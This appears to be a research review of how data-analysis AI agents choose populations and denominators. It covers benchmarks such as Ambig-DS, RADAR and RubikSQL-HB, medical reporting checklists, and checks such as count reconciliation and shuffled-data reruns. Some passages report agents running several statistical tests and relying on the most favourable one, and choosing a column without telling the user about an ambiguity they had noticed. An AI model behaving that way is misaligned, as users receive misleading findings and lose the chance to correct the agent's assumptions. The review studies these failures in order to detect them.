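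The sample is also small. If correct clarifications, abstentions and refusals count as successes, QueryProof succeeded on 54% of tasks and the larger model on 30%. The 80 tasks come from only ten templates, and tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of 11 to 38 points for the 24-point difference. When Lee allowed for the shared templates, the interval widened to −13 to 56 points, so QueryProof may be no better than the larger model overall.

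Lee's scoring program had denominator problems of its own. Of the six faults that Lee corrected in it, three were denominator errors:

- The false success rate divided by all tasks instead of by answers. For QueryProof's final results, that would have given 16% instead of 35%.
- The cost per correct answer divided by every correct response, including refusals, which made systems that often decline look cheap.
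- A measure of how well the agent's confidence matched its accuracy covered all tasks instead of only the answers it returned.

Lee explains that each was a plausible reading of a vaguely named metric. The paper now defines every rate with a formula that states its denominator, in effect a small semantic layer for the benchmark.

### Asking the user

A model can also decide for itself when to ask a clarifying question. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) made 51 prediction tasks ambiguous by hiding which column the agent should predict. In a task about bike rentals, for example, "predict count" became "predict value", and the data had two plausible columns, named `val_1` and `val_2`. The five models tested by May 2026 predicted the wrong quantity in 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of tasks. When they could ask one question of another model that had the answer,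 the error rates fell to between 2% and 24%.

The agents often noticed the ambiguity but rarely invited the user to correct their choice. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the ambiguity in its working notes in 64% of the runs that Stoisser and colleagues examined. Its final answers named the column it had chosen in 75% of runs but never suggested that the user might want the other one. For a rate, naming the choice would be enough to avoid a denominator error. Claude Haiku 4.5 named its choice in only 12% of its answers.

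Whether the models asked a question depended heavily on their instructions. One version allowed a question, while the other told them to ask only if they couldn't otherwise solve the task and warned of a penalty for needless questions.

| Model | Allowed to ask: ambiguous tasks | Allowed to ask: clear tasks | Warned: ambiguous tasks | Warned: clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
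| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 88% | 96% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% | 98% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |

Each figure is the share of tasks in which the model asked a question. How annoying this would be in practice depends on how often requests are ambiguous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would ask 94 useful questions and 585 needless ones if simply allowed to ask. With the warning, it would ask 33 useful and 36 needless ones, and wouldn't ask about the other 67 ambiguous requests.

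Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well with the warning, but two unlabelled columns are an unusually obvious sign that something is missing. In a separate set of 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues removed only the sentence explaining how they would score the predictions. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification in 70% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 in none. An unstated population is probably more like this case, because the data look normal and the agent can proceed with a default. The study didn't test ambiguous populations, and its models all predate GPT-6.

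To ask fewer questions, an agent could first compute the rate for each reasonable population, then interrupt the manager only if the rates differ widely, as they do for the help desk.

### Maintenance and wrong definitions

Someone has to write the definitions and keep them up to date. The document in the retail test took about 9,000 characters for 25 tables. At that rate, documenting 70,000 datasets, the number OpenAI's internal agent searches, would take about 25 million characters. A company could start with its most used metrics, but an agent would still have to guess the definitions of the rest.

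Definitions can also be wrong. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, the BIRD benchmark supplies a short hint about the data with each question. The hints raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55%, but later audits found that roughly 7–10% of the hints were missing or incorrect. In QueryProof, a faulty rule about which tables a query may join rejected correct queries. Lee traced 21 of the agent's 33 failures on the 240 development tasks to defects in its rules and code, and the other 12 to the language model.

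A wrong definition does more damage than a single wrong query because every report that uses it repeats the error. The figures then match across reports, which makes them look more reliable. QueryProof's checks wouldn't necessarily catch the error, because they rely on the same semantic layer as the answers.

A correct definition can still be the wrong one for a question. The `satisfaction_rate` entry above defines a share of rated tickets. If a manager asks about all tickets and the agent matches the question to that metric, the software will return 80% every time, even though that figure covers only rated tickets.

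## Checking the population during and after the computation

Counting the tickets behind the 80% would reveal the mismatch. An agent can reconcile its counts by recording the number of rows before and after each filter and join, explaining every change, and comparing the totals with the population in the question.

### Reconciling the counts

Suppose an agent keeps the closed tickets, joins them to the ratings, and then joins the result to the messages.

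| Step | Rows | Different tickets | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load last quarter's tickets | 1,000 | 1,000 | Matches the help desk's quarterly report |
| Keep closed tickets | 700 | 700 | 300 tickets are still open |
| Join to ratings | 400 | 400 | Customers didn't rate 300 closed tickets |
| Join to messages | 1,040 | 400 | Each ticket appears once per message |

The third column matters because a row count alone can mislead. The last join produces 1,040 rows, close to the expected 1,000, but they cover only 400 tickets and give a satisfaction rate of 62%.

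*Coding*, a teaching text on working with code that language models write, gives the basic rule that the rows before a step must equal the rows kept plus the rows dropped. The rule works only if the agent counts the dropped rows separately. For example, if a step keeps 700 of 1,000 tickets and the agent subtracts to get 300 dropped tickets, the totals will always match. If the agent instead counts the tickets marked "open" and finds 260, the total is 40 short, and it may discover that another 40 tickets are "on hold".

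The same text recommends checking that fractions add up to 1 and that group counts add up to the total. For the help desk, only the second check helps. The satisfactory and unsatisfactory shares, 80% and 20%, add up to 100%, but the counts, 320 and 80, add up to 400 instead of 1,000. Comparing counts with the total also catches rows dropped during grouping, which is a common fault. The Python data library pandas, for example, by default leaves out rows that are blank in the grouping column.

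The total used to check the group counts should come from a separate source, like the expected count in the agent's declaration. In one exercise, a query finds 152, 124 and 68 penguins of three species, and the reader compares the sum with the number of lines in the original file. *Coding* also suggests deleting one species to confirm that the checks then fail.

### Participant counts in medical research

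Medical journals have promoted this kind of accounting since 1996, when the first version of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) appeared. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, with a diagram of how many people the researchers assessed, randomised, treated, followed up and analysed. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) added items on who is in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data. For every primary and secondary outcome, authors must now also give the number of participants analysed and the number with data at each time point.

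A trial needs a separate denominator for each time point, because people may answer one questionnaire and miss the next. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reprints an example from a trial of exercise after surgery. In the group that received usual care, 46 of 150 people (31%) had moderate to severe pain at six weeks, 30 of 133 (23%) at six months and 43 of 139 (31%) at twelve months. The denominators show that at least six of the people who answered at twelve months had not answered at six months. Someone who saw only the percentages might think the same patients had improved and then relapsed.

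The guidance also tells authors to define the group instead of using labels such as "per protocol", which usually means the participants who followed the trial plan. "Active customers" in a company report also needs a definition.

Researchers have often left these numbers out. In *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues (2011) examined 469 trial reports indexed in the second half of 2009 and found that 263 (56%) had a flow diagram. Of the 236 diagrams from trials with the most common design, only 128 (54%) gave the number of people in the main analysis for each group, and 18 (8%) were complete. In some diagrams the numbers didn't add up, though the reviewers did not check this systematically.

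Much of the missing information was elsewhere in the articles. The reviewers read the full text of 54 reports with incomplete diagrams and found the number analysed in 51. Finding the missing details took a median of six minutes per article, longer than most people will spend checking a percentage in a business summary.

More recent trials seem to report the most important count, the number of participants in the main analysis, more often. All 120 reports in *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* gave this number, but only 74 (62%) gave the number of infants screened and 66 (55%) gave a complete account. A review of 16,604 trials found that journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items, but this may be because such journals attract more careful authors.

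The help desk's data are observational because nobody assigned customers to groups at random. The checklist for observational studies is STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology). Researchers who follow it report the number of individuals at each stage, the reasons for nonparticipation, and the number with missing data for each variable. *Factors Predicting the Outcome in Patients With Acute Encephalitis Syndrome* reproduces the checklist's wording for these items.

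The last of these would catch the `AVG(satisfied)` error even if the agent never filtered the table. The agent could truthfully report 1,000 tickets at every stage, but it would also have to report 600 blanks in the rating column. Human authors are much better at reporting counts at each stage than at reporting missing data. All 165 Chinese public health dissertations in *Evaluation of the reporting quality of observational studies* gave numbers at each stage, but only 11 (7%) reported on missing data. Authors in Iranian medical journals rarely reported the participants they had excluded, according to *Adherence to the Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology Statement*.

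Software can produce these counts automatically, so an agent has less excuse than a busy doctor for omitting them. For the help desk, they fit in one sentence: customers opened 1,000 tickets last quarter, staff closed 700, and customers rated 400 and marked 320 as satisfactory.

### How RADAR checks an agent's operations

RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues built to catch silent errors, records counts while the agent works. The agent must choose from eight types of operation, each with fixed fields. A Scan loads a table, and RADAR stores the table's columns and row count. A Probe reports a column's values, range and share of blanks. A Query must name the tables it reads and the table it creates, so RADAR can compare the SQL with its existing records of those tables.

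One of RADAR's rules covers filters for values the column doesn't contain. If an agent asks for `country = 'United States'` and the only values are "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns those two values. It does so only when a Probe has listed each different non-blank value in the column exactly once and the number of values doesn't exceed a fixed limit. A preview of a few rows could easily omit a valid country, and rejecting the filter on that evidence would push the agent away from a correct query.

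The rule checks only that a filter's value exists in the data. Suppose some help desk teams mark finished tickets "closed" and others mark them "resolved". RADAR would reject a filter for "completed", because no ticket has that status, but would accept a filter for "closed", even though it leaves out every "resolved" ticket. The agent could use the Probe's list to spot the omission, but no rule requires it to.

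Other rules work similarly. If a query combines two tables without saying how to match their rows, RADAR prompts the agent to add a matching condition or confirm that the query should return every combination. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR sends back details of the values involved but accepts the result, because an empty result can be correct. An inner join that loses one year of data breaks none of these rules. In the case Yan and colleagues describe, the agent found that the year was missing by inspecting the result, and RADAR only recorded what the inspection showed.

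### What RADAR improved

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent from the earlier audit, using the same 1,054 tasks and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Percentages in the table are shares of delivered answers, and counts marked "about" are calculated from them.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered answers | 970 | 1,030 |
| All silent errors | 405 (41.8%) | 289 (28.1%) |
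| Transformation errors | about 120 (12.4%) | about 38 (3.7%) |
| Scope or selection errors | about 171 (17.6%) | about 161 (15.6%) |

Transformation errors account for about 82 of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided, and scope errors for only about ten. Scope errors fell from 17.6% to 15.6% of delivered answers, partly because RADAR delivered 60 more answers, which enlarged the denominator. As a share of all tasks, they fell from about 16.2% to 15.3%. Scope errors made up 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and 56% of RADAR's.

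The rejections account for only part of the overall improvement. Turning off the checks, feedback and automatic repairs raised RADAR's silent errors from 289 to 377. Leaving the checks on but giving the agent only file metadata at the start raised them to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. Good information about the files seems to matter at least as much as checking the operations.

RADAR also helps a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. With Luna, it scored 0.74 on KramaBench, while the best of the other agents scored 0.61. However, Yan and colleagues report silent errors only for DeepSeek, so we don't know how RADAR affects Luna's choice of population. The checks may also reduce accuracy on easy questions. On the easy questions in DABStep, RADAR got 80.6% right and DS-STAR got 86.1%, although RADAR did far better on the hard ones.

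### Why the choice of population is hard to check

RADAR's rules compare operations with the data, which can expose errors such as a join without a matching condition or a filter for a nonexistent country. A query for the average of 400 ratings conflicts only with the manager's question, and Yan and colleagues deliberately leave it to the agent to compare the query with the question.

If the agent has declared an expected count, a program can detect a mismatch, but it can't determine whether the manager meant all tickets or only closed ones.

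A second model could also check the query against the question and correct the query. Evidence suggests that such corrections help in some cases and do harm in others.

### Corrections that fix one count and break another

In *RubikSQL-HB*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) had the model qwen3.7-plus write five queries for each of 500 database questions. A judge, qwen3.8-max, could run more queries before choosing one of the five or writing its own. The full system answered 75.2% of the questions correctly. Taking the most common result of the five queries got 70.4% right, no better than always taking the first query (71.2%).

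One development question shows why voting can fail. It asked for a monthly average over a year, but the data had entries for only six months. Three queries divided the total of 104 by 6, and two divided it by 12. The judge counted the entries in each month, which explained the disagreement, but the data alone could not settle which divisor was right. The judge chose the minority answer, dividing by 12, because the question asked about the whole year.

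In another case, all five queries calculated a percentage of playing cards but divided by the sum of the cards' costs. The judge wrote a new query that divided by the number of cards. Such corrections are rare, and in two repeated studies the system made none in the 456 cases where all five queries were wrong.

Medical databases often have several examination rows per patient, so a query can count the wrong unit. Adding `DISTINCT`, which counts each value once, corrected two queries that should have counted patients but broke two that should have counted examinations. A reviewer that treats repeated patient IDs as a mistake will therefore make some correct answers wrong.

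Jia and colleagues also tested a reviewer that examined the judge's answer when warning signs appeared, such as an empty result or blank cells. In a paired study, it made two repairs and two regressions, so the number of correct answers stayed the same. In the main run, the score rose from 373 to 376 of 500, which could be chance. One regression came from removing a suspicious-looking filter that excluded posts without tags, as the question required.

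Narrower corrections did better than a broad audit. On 330 development questions, five sets of checks with precise conditions raised the number of correct answers from 257 to 270, and no set made a correct answer wrong when it was applied. One set corrected two answers by replacing a wrong denominator in percentages with a count of rows. But the developers designed and selected the checks using the same 330 questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. The broader audit, which checked which unit was being counted, was tested on 216 other questions. It corrected four answers and made eight correct answers wrong.

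It may be safer to let a reviewer question a denominator but not change it. The agent could then show the user both counts or look for the definition it needs.

### Matching each number to a query

The result of a correct query can still be reported wrongly. AggChecker, which Saehan Jo, Immanuel Trummer and colleagues presented in 2019, finds numerical claims in the finished text, generates many possible database queries for each one, and marks claims that seem inconsistent with the data. Users can see and correct the suggested queries. The developers tested it on 53 public articles containing 392 claims, and it found at least one error in roughly a third of the articles.

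Suppose such a tool checks the sentence "Customers were satisfied with 80% of support tickets". It would find `AVG(satisfied)`, which returns 0.8, and might mark the claim as correct. To catch the error, the tool would have to compare "support tickets" with the rows that the query counted, so it would need the count of filled cells, 400. Checking the query's filters would not be enough, because this query has none.

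*Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents HeroSQL, a system that instead checks the query against the question. It breaks a query into its main operations and then into details such as filter conditions, and a trained network estimates whether this structure matches the question. The researchers made training examples by changing small parts of correct queries so that they still ran but answered a different question. HeroSQL detected mismatches better on average than earlier methods, but it does not check the sentence that reports the result.

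The two approaches would work well together, but neither directly compares the description of the population with the rows. To avoid this problem, software could write that part of the sentence from a template, using both numbers from the query's record to produce "320 of the 400 tickets with a rating (80%)". A later summary could still drop "with a rating", so the final text would need the same check.

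### Rerunning an agent on data without a signal

Another way to test an agent is to give it data for which the right answer is known. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2-Codex and 11 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. They shuffled each column separately, which keeps its values but destroys the relationships between columns, so an agent that still finds a relationship is responding to noise.

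The agent analysed the original and shuffled versions of each dataset 100 times each and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The runs also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as column names or a hint about the expected answer. Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the original data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check measures how similar the answers are on the two versions:

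overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*,

where *f* and *g* are the distributions of answers for the original and shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passed if it was below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks and six failed at least one. On five of the six that failed, the agent's average answer was below 50, so failing a check usually didn't mean that the agent tended towards an unsupported "yes". The sixth, about California schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent leaned towards "yes" without clearly distinguishing the data from noise. A single run could still produce a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets, which matters more in practice.

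Asking the agent how sure it was would not have replaced the reruns. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual results (0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on the shuffled data). When the agent found relationships in shuffled data, it had sometimes misunderstood statistical significance, or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

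These checks are poor at detecting wrong denominators. Shuffling the help desk's rating column still leaves 320 satisfactory ratings, 80 unsatisfactory ones and 600 blanks, so `AVG(satisfied)` still returns 80%. A relationship produced by selection can also pass these checks. In the hospital example, people without disease A were much more likely to have disease B because the data included only hospital patients. Shuffling would remove that relationship, and the difference between the original and shuffled results would look like a real signal.

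Someone could also test the denominator directly by adding 1,000 unrated tickets to a copy of the table and asking the agent again what share of all tickets got a satisfactory rating. The correct answer would fall from 32% to 16%. If the agent answers 80% both times, it is leaving out the unrated tickets.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | How well researchers have tested it |
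|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation of counts | Lost and duplicated rows, if the agent also counts different cases | A population that is wrong from the start, unless an outside total exists | Long use in medicine, but the studies above measure how fully people report counts, not how many errors this prevents |
| Number analysed and number missing for each result | Blanks that an average skips | A wrong choice among clearly described populations | Several reviews of human authors, none of data agents |
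| RADAR's rules | Filter values that don't exist and joins without a matching condition | Valid queries about the wrong population | 1,054 tasks, with silent errors counted for one model |
| A model that reviews and rewrites queries | Some wrong denominators and units of count | Most errors that all the first attempts share; it also breaks correct answers | 500 public questions, with no clear gain from the reviewer |
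| Narrow automatic corrections | Specific, recurring counting errors | Anything outside their conditions | 330 questions, which the developers also used to design them |
| Matching numbers in a text to queries | Numbers that no plausible query produces | A correct number with the wrong population in words | 53 articles for AggChecker |
| Reruns on shuffled data | Conclusions that the agent also reaches from noise | Wrong denominators and selection effects | 11 datasets and mainly one agent |
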